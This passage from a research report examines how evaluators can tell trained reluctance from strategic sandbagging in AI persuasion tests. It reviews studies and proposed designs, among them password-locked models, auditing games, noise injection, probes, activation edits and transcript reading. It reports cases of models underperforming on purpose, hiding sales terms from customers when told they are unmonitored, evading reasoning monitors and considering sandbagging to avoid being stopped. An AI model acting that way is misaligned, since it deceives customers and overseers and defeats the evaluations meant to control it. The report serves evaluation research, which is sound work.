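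Whether a low persuasion score comes from trained reluctance or strategic withholding also affects what else a developer can claim about the model. Dassanayake and colleagues describe three arguments that a model will not cause harm through manipulation. The developer can argue that the model is unable to manipulate people, that safeguards would catch it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. Trained reluctance undermines the argument from inability, but a refusal to manipulate is at least modest evidence that the model is trustworthy. Strategic withholding undermines the arguments from both inability and trustworthiness. It also casts doubt on the model's other test results, because a model that hid its persuasiveness to avoid retraining would have the same reason to hide other abilities.

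Deliberately feeble answers are harder to judge. They could protect the public, since a scammer would waste time on pitches that do not work. Panfilov and colleagues showed a similar benefit against an automated jailbreak. When they instructed a Qwen model to fake its answers, the attack soon appeared to succeed, but 96% of the harmful-looking outputs showed internal signs of deception. The researchers still advise against encouraging the behaviour, because dishonesty towards malicious users could spread to other situations. Training a model to deceive only scammers would also be hard, since a scammer and a tester can send the same request.

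## Telling the two apart from behaviour

Trained reluctance depends on what the tester asks for, while strategic withholding depends on what a high score would cause. Testers can vary both and see which one changes the score. They need only control over the prompt and enough participants, not access to the model's weights.

### A two-by-two experiment

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on persuasion, so the design below is a proposal and its results are invented.

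The testers give the model either a harmless task, such as getting people to visit a free museum, or a harmful one, such as frightening them into buying a useless supplement. In a note added to the prompt, they also tell the model either that the results of this test will not affect any model or that the developer will restrict and retrain models with high scores. The testers randomly assign participants to the four resulting combinations, or cells. Participants never see the notes, so the notes can affect them only through what the model writes.

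The table shows the persuasive effect, in points, that different kinds of underperformance would produce.

| Cause of underperformance | Harmless, no consequence | Harmless, retraining | Harmful, no consequence | Harmful, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reluctance | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Strategic withholding | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Reluctance plus milder withholding | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Withholding on harmful topics only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

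In the mixed case, reluctance lowers each harmful cell by 6 points and withholding lowers each retraining cell by 3 points. The last row shows a model that expects only its results on dangerous topics to count against it.

The pattern 10, 10, 4, 4 does not prove reluctance, because the model may be worse at selling useless supplements than at recommending museums. Testing a helpful-only version of the model can help separate these explanations. Comparing the two notes avoids this problem because the topic stays the same.

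### How many people it needs

Call the cells A, B, C and D, in the order of the table. The testers want to know how much the threat of retraining lowers the score on average, and whether it lowers the score more on harmful topics (the *interaction*):

consequence effect = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

interaction = (C − D) − (A − B)

Suppose individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each cell has n people. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is 15/√n for the consequence effect and 30/√n for the interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Detecting a difference of 3 points therefore takes:

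consequence effect: n = (2.8 × 15 / 3)² = 196 people per cell

interaction: n = (2.8 × 30 / 3)² = 784 people per cell

The whole experiment needs about 784 people for the consequence effect and 3,136 for the interaction, or 196 and 784 per cell. With a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, the figures per cell rise to about 348 and 1,394. Neither calculation includes a control group, because the testers would subtract the same control result from A and B, and likewise from C and D. They would need a control group for each topic to compare harmless topics with harmful ones.

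The smaller experiment can still detect some interactions. If a model withholds 6 points in cell D and nothing elsewhere, the consequence effect is 3 points and the interaction is 6, so 196 people per cell give an 80% chance of detecting each.

A careful sandbagger that gives up only 1 point is much harder to catch, because detecting a consequence effect of that size takes 1,764 people per cell, or 7,056 in total. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants, so a large developer could run a test this large, but probably not for every new model.

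### Whether the model believes the note

The experiment works only if the model believes the notes. In *Propensities Please*, where a note presents ordinary data-analysis questions as a dangerous-capability test, Kimi K2.6 sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and none of those without it. The comparison resembles cells A and B, since the task itself is harmless. However, the system prompt had told the model to underperform covertly, so the 43% doesn't show how often it would sandbag without that instruction.

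When Kimi answered honestly despite the note, it often doubted the note's description of the test. The researchers then trained Kimi on synthetic documents written as if the penalty for high scores were real. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

The same problem affects tests that vary the signs of monitoring. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* compares baseline scores with scores in benign and adversarial contexts, and testers could do the same with persuasion scores. But a model told that nobody is watching may not believe it. In another test from *Propensities Please*, Kimi sold fitness memberships under a prompt that told it to care only about sales and to hide this whenever its developers might be reading. Customers who learned about the cancellation terms were much less likely to sign up.

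When a customer asked whether there was anything they should know, Kimi left out the terms in 3 of 100 conversations. Adding a notice that monitoring was off raised this only to 11 of 100, so a tester who relied on the notice alone would have seen Kimi act as a mostly honest salesperson. After training on synthetic documents that made the notice credible, Kimi left out the terms 90% of the time.

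A flat result across the two notes is therefore weak evidence against withholding. Testers should also probably expect this result from current models. The researchers first looked for models that would hide a bad goal without being told to. They gave 13 open-weight reasoning models tests that included threats such as decommissioning, and found none that reliably did.

### When the test itself makes a model cautious

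A model may become more reluctant when it recognises a test, which could make trained reluctance look like withholding. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on refusals in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, and added different notes about monitoring.

| Note added to the prompt | Rise in refusals, harmful prompts | Rise in refusals, harmless prompts |
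|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged for service quality | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| A safety team reviews the logs | 7.1 points | 1.8 points |
| This is a scored safety evaluation | 13.8 points | 3.9 points |

Strategic calculation seems unlikely here, because none of these notes gave the model a reason to avoid a high score and the models answered with their reasoning modes off. But refusals rose more on harmful prompts, and a model that withholds only on harmful topics would also produce that pattern.

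If an attempt moves people by 12 points and a refusal moves nobody, the note about a safety evaluation would lower the persuasion score by about 1.7 points on harmful topics and 0.5 on harmless ones. A tester who put such a note in only one column would find a consequence effect of about 1.1 points even if the model withheld nothing. Weakened answers could add to this error.

Refusal rates also vary with the kind of test a model takes a request to be. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted 26,845 of Qwen3-32B's answers to harmful requests by whether its reasoning mentioned a test and, if so, what kind. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing the model's safety.

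These are correlations on 55 prompts that the researchers chose because they often made the model suspect a test. Some prompts may both look like safety tests and invite refusal, but comparing answers to the same prompt still left a gap of 32.1 points between the two kinds of suspected test. The researchers also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this raised or lowered compliance, so it does not show what caused the gap.

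Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores, while Garg and colleagues cite one that found only a limited effect. Testers can reduce the problem by saying in both notes that the conversation is part of a persuasion evaluation and changing only what happens to high scorers. Evaluation awareness should then be similar in both columns.

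The threat of retraining could still make the model more cautious, because it implies that the developer considers persuasion dangerous. A third note, saying that the developer will restrict and retrain models with *low* scores, could help test this. A model that is protecting itself should try harder under this note than under the original threat. If the mention of retraining simply makes a model more cautious, its score should fall under both threats.

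A model might also take the threat as a hint about what the tester wants. Some published experiments go further and instruct the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study whose system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The prompt in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* combines its threat of deletion with a suggestion to give wrong answers. A model that scores low under such prompts may just be doing what the prompt told it to do.

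A persuasion test should therefore state the consequence of a high score without advising the model how to respond. Testers could also choose a consequence that implies no disapproval, such as replacing high-scoring models because they cost more to run. If the model's score still falls, self-protection becomes a more likely explanation than obedience.

### Scores below chance

A multiple-choice score well below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them. In clinical use, such a score is strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake symptoms don't score that low.

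*Below-Chance Blindness* applied the principle to three small language models in a preregistered study. The prompt told each model to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the twelve accuracy scores was significantly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, and the third, Llama-3-8B, favoured options E and F, as mentioned earlier.

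The models that ignored the instruction to underperform could still avoid right answers. Their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% when they were prompted to pick the least likely option. They therefore failed to score below chance because of how they interpreted "underperform".

The cluster of answers on E and F might have come from the questions themselves, because the options had always appeared in the same order. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* checked this by rotating the options. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. The preregistered test, which tracked individual questions, was inconclusive, so the evidence that Llama favours E comes from the overall distribution of answers.

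A more capable model might not leave such a pattern. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, models trained to underperform imitated weaker models and so evaded detection methods that used only their outputs.

Below-chance testing does not carry over directly to an open conversation, which has no right answers and so no chance level. Zero persuasive effect cannot serve as the chance level, because even a clumsy message may move people a little. A negative effect is not a sign of sandbagging either, since a model can produce one by openly arguing the other side, as GPT-5.2 did on conspiracy theories.

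Testers could get a chance level back by showing the model pairs of messages that an earlier study had tried on people and asking which message in each pair persuaded more of them. A model that guessed would average 50%, and over 200 pairs it would score below 43% only about 2% of the time. A model that scored below 43% would probably be recognising the stronger message and choosing the other one. This would reveal knowledge of what persuades people, but the model could still be poor at holding a persuasive conversation.

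### A statistical test based on the running score

A model that wants to stay below a limit has to hold back more as it approaches that limit. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. They tried it only on simulated agents, not language models.

In each of 50 rounds, an agent chooses one of five actions. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average and the safest scores 2.4. If the running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut the agent down or retrain it, and it loses everything it has earned. If it stays below the limit, they release it for T′ further rounds, in which it can use the most dangerous action freely. Before the test ends, the value of the agent's best strategy is:

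value = expected reward during the rest of the test + P(passing) × T′ × 78.4

The reward in the first term includes the loss if the agent fails. With a limit of 500 points and 100 rounds after release, the agent can keep less than 500 points from the test but expects 7,840 afterwards if it passes. The agent therefore does better by holding back.

The statistical test compares how probable the observed scores are if the agent is following the best strategy for passing with how probable they are if it is incompetent and always uses the safest action. For example, a score of 90 has a probability of 0.75 under the most dangerous action and 0.01 under the safest. If an agent gets several such scores early on and then almost nothing but zeros, sandbagging is a far better explanation than incompetence.

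The test separated the two almost perfectly when the limit was 500 points. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless, even if the agent expected only 100 rounds after release. An agent under a limit this strict has to use the safest action nearly all the time, which makes it look incompetent. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict a test is and how much freedom they might have after passing it.

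The published test distinguishes sandbagging from incompetence, but it doesn't include trained reluctance as a possible explanation. It also requires the probability of each score under each action, which nobody knows for persuasion. In most persuasion tests, each conversation starts afresh, so the model has no running total to react to.

Testers could tell the model that the developer will retrain it once it has persuaded 20 people, and that it has persuaded 3 so far in one version of the prompt and 19 in another. A withholding model has a reason to try less hard at 19, while a reluctant model should behave the same at either number, since both prompts contain the same request and the same threat. The test works only if the model believes the claim.

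### Reading the model's reasoning

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can show why a score is low. One model might refuse and write that frightening people is wrong, while another might produce a dull pitch and write that it is doing so to avoid retraining. Testers could sort the conversations in each cell of the two-by-two design by the reason given. In the fitness membership test, oversight appeared as the main reason for Kimi's behaviour in 99 of its 100 monitored transcripts.

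Evidence from a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI prompted it to sandbag without getting caught, it seemed able to evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less reasoning.

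Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI tried to make the model evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra sandbags by choice. OpenAI also found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But the results do make reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence of honest effort. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and their monitor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2% if the monitor would catch 80% of cases, but only to about 8% if it would catch 20%.

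Persuasion may be an especially hard case. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. Writing a dull sales pitch is probably such a task. OpenAI also notes that one often cannot tell from actions alone whether poor performance is deliberate.

Models also often write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI, found this in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

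If a model's reasoning describes a plan to underperform, that is much stronger evidence for sandbagging than the lack of such a plan is against it. Testers should still check that the prompt did not suggest the plan, and that the model's answers were weaker when its reasoning included one.

### If the model ignores the stated consequences

A model that sandbags carefully may treat every test as if it has consequences and underperform whichever note it is given. Its scores could then match those of a reluctant or an unskilled model. The table lists the main explanations that each result leaves open, assuming that both notes mention an evaluation.

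| Result (cells A, B, C, D) | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 4, 4 | Trained reluctance, less skill on harmful topics, or withholding on harmful topics under either note |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | Lack of skill, weak elicitation, broad reluctance, or withholding in every cell |
| 10, 4, 10, 4 | Strategic withholding, or obedience to a perceived hint |
| 10, 10, 10, 4 | Withholding on harmful topics, or reluctance that grows when the note makes the topic seem dangerous |

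The last two results are useful even if testers never learn why the score fell. The model moved people by 10 points on a harmful topic in cell C, so the 4 points in cell D cannot be the limit of its ability. A developer could no longer use the lower score in an inability argument.

A large drop from A to B is also hard to explain as ordinary caution, because the topic is harmless. In the study by Garg and colleagues, telling a model about a safety test raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 3.9 points, and by 1.1 points in English. If attempts move people by 12 points, a 3.9-point rise in refusals would lower the score by about half a point, far less than the 6-point drop in the table.

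If the result is 4, 4, 4, 4, the testers could repeat the experiment with a helpful-only version of the model. A high score from that version would make it unlikely that the original model lacks the skill, unless removing the refusals also made the model more persuasive. Another set of low scores would leave the question open, because helpful-only models can sandbag too.

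## Telling the two apart with access to the model's weights

Testers who have a model's weights can change the model as well as the prompt. If a chatbot moves people by only 4 points whatever the testers tell it about the consequences, they can disturb its weights or train it a little further, then check whether it becomes more persuasive. They can also examine its internal activity while it writes. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on maths, exam questions and code, where they can count right answers, so applying them to persuasion requires some extrapolation.

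### Models with a known hidden skill

To find out whether a test can reveal a hidden skill, researchers need a model known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by *password-locking*, which means training a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The difference between the model's scores with and without the password measures the hidden skill.

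*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used password-locking in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team built both from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained them to imitate one with 8 billion, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges.

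The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed weak for its size.

### Adding noise

In noise injection, testers score the model, add small random numbers to its weights, and score it again. They repeat this with more noise and with different random numbers. An ordinary model's score should fall steadily, but a sandbagging model's score may rise first if the noise disrupts the habit of underperforming before it damages the skill that habit hides. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* credits the method to Tice and colleagues, who found in 2024 that noise sometimes improved sandbagging models, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

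The result is an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score at any noise level / score without noise

The researchers tried a version of this after the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it performed well. Cedar's accuracy rose by up to a quarter on two tasks, but it often rose almost as much when Cedar had its password and was hiding nothing. The method had worked much better on models prompted to sandbag, where noise typically doubled the score. The researchers conclude that the method is unreliable and does not separate sandbagging from ordinary weak elicitation.

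Picking the best of several scores also raises the result by chance, which would be a serious problem for persuasion because the scores are so noisy. Suppose a model moves people by 5 points, and adding noise to its weights doesn't change that. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with 225 people has a standard error of 1 point. The best of five such tests will average about 6.2 points, for a ratio of about 1.2. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the noise level with one group of participants and measuring the effect with another.

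### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Testers can also train the suspect model on examples of the task done well and measure how much its score rises. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even if each was locked with its own password.

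The quality of the demonstrations limited the result. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model usually stayed well below its full ability, however many examples it saw. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. This often worked, but it did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a very poor model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

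In the auditing contest, the blue team trained models on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it was sandbagging. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points when the researchers trained it after the contest. Giving Oak its password had raised the same score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was much larger than the amount Oak had been hiding.

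Models that were not hiding any ability sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

The demonstrations must also match the situation in which the model underperforms. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail school maths problems when the prompt carried a label about an external audit. Training one of these models on correct solutions without the label did not improve its accuracy on labelled problems, which went from 4% to 1%. In an earlier test on another small model, with only 25 questions, demonstrations that included the label raised accuracy from 4% to 24%. Demonstrations for a persuasion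 test should therefore use the test's own instructions and topics, along with anything in the prompt that reveals that it is an evaluation.

### Reading internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's *activations* as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Testers record activations on examples they can label, such as honest and dishonest statements, and train the probe to distinguish them. They then run the probe on transcripts of the test they are worried about. A high score means the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples.

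The blue team got its labelled examples by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, and the researchers later confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password. But double negatives also produced high scores, which made Baobab look deceptive. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not. After the contest, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on examples of sandbagging, but these also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

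Probes can also detect the wrong thing. Soopal and colleagues trained probes that could tell their sandbagging models from the original models almost perfectly. The same kind of probe also flagged 99% of the examples from models with harmless fine-tuning, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Training new probes to tell each sandbagger from a harmlessly fine-tuned model fixed this within one training run, but these probes met the researchers' standard on only one of five other runs. A probe that separates a deployed model from its helpful-only version could have the same fault, since the helpful-only version has usually had extra training.

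A deception probe seems particularly unsuited to a manipulation test. A model that does its best to sell a useless supplement has to deceive the customer, so it should score high on the probe. A model that holds back by giving a dull, truthful description might score low.

The probes in these studies also do not distinguish trained reluctance from strategic withholding, because their training examples contrast honesty with dishonesty, or sandbagging with normal effort. Signs of refusal inside a model can be misleading. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, on the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The most active feature during the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything.

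Testers can also edit activations. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) recorded models' activations on 40 questions, once while the models answered honestly and once while they sandbagged. The average difference between the two gave a direction for each layer. They then let the models sandbag on new questions, but at a single layer they reset the activations along that direction to the honest value.

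The edit recovered the hidden performance in 28 of 33 runs where a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. According to Tan and colleagues, the edit has to come after the last layer that records the intention to sandbag and before the model's answer is fixed. It failed at every layer on models locked by circuit breaking, a method that pushes the internal state away from its original values across many layers.

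All these runs used multiple-choice questions on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also needs examples of the same model performing honestly, which a tester with an unexplained persuasion score does not have. A model produces a persuasive message over hundreds of words, so there may be no single point at which to intervene.

### How the blue team did

In the first phase of the contest, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

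| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly accused all three of the other models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rules probably made these figures more extreme, because to win, the team had to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each of the other models at most 50%.

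In phase two, the blue team ran out of time to build demonstrations for the hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement there and dropped its correct suspicion. It never trained Yew at all. The contest had only five models and one blue team, so it cannot give reliable error rates. It does show that bringing out a hidden skill can be easier than proving that a model was hiding it, and the researchers recommend that developers concentrate on bringing out hidden skills for now.

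### What a rise in the score means

If noise or a few demonstrations raise a model's score, and the demonstrations did not teach it anything new, the model was able to do better than it did. The higher score does not show why the model underperformed, because both methods may also disrupt its trained tendency to refuse.

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports this problem for noise added to a model's activations, in tests using harmful requests that models usually refuse. Noise in the weights could plausibly have the same effect. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid safety training.

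This matters little in a maths test, where there is hardly any reluctance to disturb, but it could account for the whole rise in a manipulation test. Suppose a reluctant model tries to manipulate people in 40% of its conversations and moves them by 10 points when it tries, for a score of 4. Noise raises the attempt rate to 70% but makes the model slightly clumsier, so each attempt moves people by 9 points. The score rises to 6.3, an improvement ratio of almost 1.6, even though the model never considered the consequences of its score.

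Training can also raise a score in other ways. The forum post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* describes training that improved the performance of models whose system prompts told them to sandbag. It worked by making the models worse at following system prompts in general, not by making them averse to sandbagging. In a persuasion test, the same effect could lower the score, because the instruction to persuade usually comes from the prompt too.

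### Removing refusals first

Testers could separate the two explanations better by removing the refusals before they train the model to persuade. Nobody appears to have published this sequence for persuasion, so it is a proposal:

1. Measure the deployed model's persuasive effect on a harmful task.
2. Remove its refusals, through anti-refusal training or by erasing the refusal direction, and measure the effect again.
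3. Fine-tune the resulting version on demonstrations of successful persuasion, and measure the effect a third time.

The table shows some possible results, in points of persuasive effect.

| Deployed model | Refusals removed | Fine-tuned to persuade | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | Trained reluctance |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | Candidate for strategic withholding |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | Some reluctance, with the last 4 points a candidate for withholding |
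| 4 | 4 | 4 | Lack of skill, or training that failed to bring the skill out |

The order matters because fine-tuning a model to persuade could remove both trained reluctance and sandbagging at once. If the result jumped straight from 4 to 12, testers still couldn't tell which had kept it low.

The auditing contest provides some support for this approach. Anti-refusal training cut refusals to nearly zero but did not raise any model's score. A single demonstration, used separately, then brought out the hidden skill in both sandbaggers. The approach would therefore have flagged both as possibly withholding ability. It would also have flagged Baobab on the science questions, where one demonstration raised its score by 10 points even though it was not sandbagging.

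In earlier studies, anti-refusal training did restore the performance of password-locked models, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that the training data in those studies was often much closer to the test. In the second step, testers should therefore train on general harmful requests and leave persuasion out. If the examples include strong sales pitches, the training could remove sandbagging along with the refusals, and a rise in persuasion at this step could come from either.

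If the second step corrects only explicit refusals, the model may still underperform in the hidden way that the same researchers warn about. A model that still wrote weak pitches, and improved only after fine-tuning, would look as if it might be withholding ability, even if its weak pitches had nothing to do with the score. Reading the second version's messages for softened answers would catch some of these cases.

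The second step, anti-refusal training, can cause a different error by damaging the model. In the contest, it lowered performance on most tasks. If it lowers a model's persuasive effect by 2 points and the demonstrations restore them, the gain looks like ability the model had been withholding. Testing each version of the model on harmless topics as well helps to reveal this error.

The main rival explanation for a gain is that fine-tuning taught the model a new skill. Testers can give the same training to a comparison model that starts at a similar score and has no known reason to hold back. If the suspect model gains 8 points and the comparison model gains 3, about 5 points remain to be explained. Detecting an excess gain of 3 points would take about 3,136 people, as many as detecting a 3-point interaction in the two-by-two experiment. Even if testers detect an excess, it may only mean that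 the comparison model learns more slowly.

Another option is to train the model on mediocre demonstrations, because it can't learn much skill from examples that lack it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that locked models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model. On two of four tasks, scores rose slightly even when the demonstrations came from the poor model that the locked one had been imitating. If demonstrations that move people by 5 points produce a model that moves them by 11, most of the rise probably comes from ability the model already had.

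A model might also resist the training used to elicit its abilities, so a score that stays low throughout does not prove inability.

If a deficit remains after the second step but disappears after the third, testers still need to test for motive. They could run the two-by-two experiment on the version from the second step. That version no longer refuses, so a drop under the threat of retraining would be easier to interpret. Training on synthetic documents can make the threat more believable, as in *Propensities Please*. This method shows whether a model is inclined to sandbag when it believes the consequences are real, but not whether it sandbagged on the original test.

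### Persuasion has no answer key

A demonstration for a maths test is either right or wrong. For persuasion, testers have to find conversations that changed people's minds, and one person's change of mind is weak evidence of how persuasive the conversation was.

Suppose the true effects of different conversations have a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences between individual listeners add a standard deviation of 15. Testers keep the tenth of conversations with the largest changes in belief. These look about 27 points better than average, but their true advantage is much smaller:

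true advantage = 1.755 × 3² / √(3² + 15²) ≈ 1 point

(The 1.755 is how far the average of the top tenth of a normal distribution lies above the overall mean, in standard deviations.) Most of the apparent quality comes from listeners who were easy to persuade. This may be partly why fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 highly persuasive political conversations brought no significant gain in the large UK study.

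Testers could get better demonstrations by showing each message to many people. With 100 readers per message, the top tenth of messages would really be 4 to 5 points better than average. Ranking 50 messages this way takes 5,000 people, and it covers only single messages, whereas a conversation depends on what the other person says.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than that, so the reward would have to come from simulated listeners or from a model trained to predict human reactions. A model trained this way may learn what scores well in the simulation instead of what persuades people, so human participants still have to provide the final score. Long training also strengthens the rival explanation that the model learned a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. In the UK study, a reward model added about 3 points to the smallest Llama model's effect, though there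 was no reason to think that model had been hiding any ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* considers the case where testers cannot judge the outcomes reliably. They could then train the model to do its best on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding, and hope that the effort carries over to other tasks. Training on one task usually improved Cedar's performance on the others, but this did not happen with Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. A model that withheld only its ability to persuade would resemble Oak.

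## What developers have tested and what a safety argument can take from it

How strongly a low persuasion score supports a safety argument depends heavily on which version of the model the developer tested. The checks in the previous sections come mostly from research papers, and a developer's own pre-release test can be much simpler.

### Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google, for example, compares its leading models with *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to get a warning before a model reaches that level.

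The main test had 610 participants in the UK, 421 in the chatbot condition and 189 who read flashcards instead. Google told the model to argue for a position and gave it manipulative techniques it could choose to use. A separate test counted how often the model used such techniques. Google based its decision mainly on how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, because this capability level concerns misuse. That makes sense, since a scammer already intends to manipulate people and needs only a model that is able to do it.

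Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results did not come near the alert threshold, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

A rough calculation supports FAR.AI's objection that these tests were too small. Even with 421 people per model, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap between two models, such as 45% of people changing their minds with one and 55% with the other. The chance of detecting a 5-point gap is only about 30%.

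Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and published results for the final one. It does not say whether any of them was helpful-only, or how often the model refused to argue. If the topics were as mild as those in Google DeepMind's later study, refusals were probably rare. Weakened answers are a bigger worry, because they would lower the score and readers could not detect them from the published figures.

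Google also ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area and found none. It reports reading transcripts by hand only for the tests of AI research and misalignment. In one of those tests, a monitor had flagged the model twice, and a third flag would have stopped it. The model wrote, "Maybe I should 'sandbag' and just finish the primary tasks", then decided to keep pursuing the secret goal that the test had given it. It was considering holding back to avoid being stopped, although that consequence was part of the task and not a result of its score. The manipulation transcripts might contain similar reasoning, so they would be worth reading by hand too, even though a deliberately dull argument is hard to recognise.

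Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and few of its responses were overtly harmful. This is useful evidence about what the model will write, but it does not show how persuasive the model would be if someone got past its reluctance.

### Where refusals belong in Google's rules

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the rules behind these tests, keeps the manipulation level but calls it exploratory. Google accepts a model that has reached none of its levels, using the inability argument that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it gives the refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks as examples of evidence.

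Google therefore treats refusals as a safeguard. But if the tested version refuses, its refusals may keep its score below the capability level, and Google's rules would then not require the closer assessment of how easily someone could get round them. The initial assessment is supposed to cover risk "without appropriate mitigations", which suggests testing a version without harmlessness training. But the framework's description of the process mentions only "various checkpoints or versions of a model".

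Google fully reassesses a later version of a model only if it finds a meaningful gain in capability that could undermine its earlier conclusion. It checks for gains using factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run lighter versions of the risk tests. If it relied on size and general benchmarks, Google could easily miss a change in persuasiveness like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o described earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute, that gap was larger than its statistical models would predict from even a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. It would be safer to run a lighter persuasion test after every substantial round of later training.

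### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI once tracked persuasion too, listing it in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (its rules on severe risks) alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each category from low to critical.

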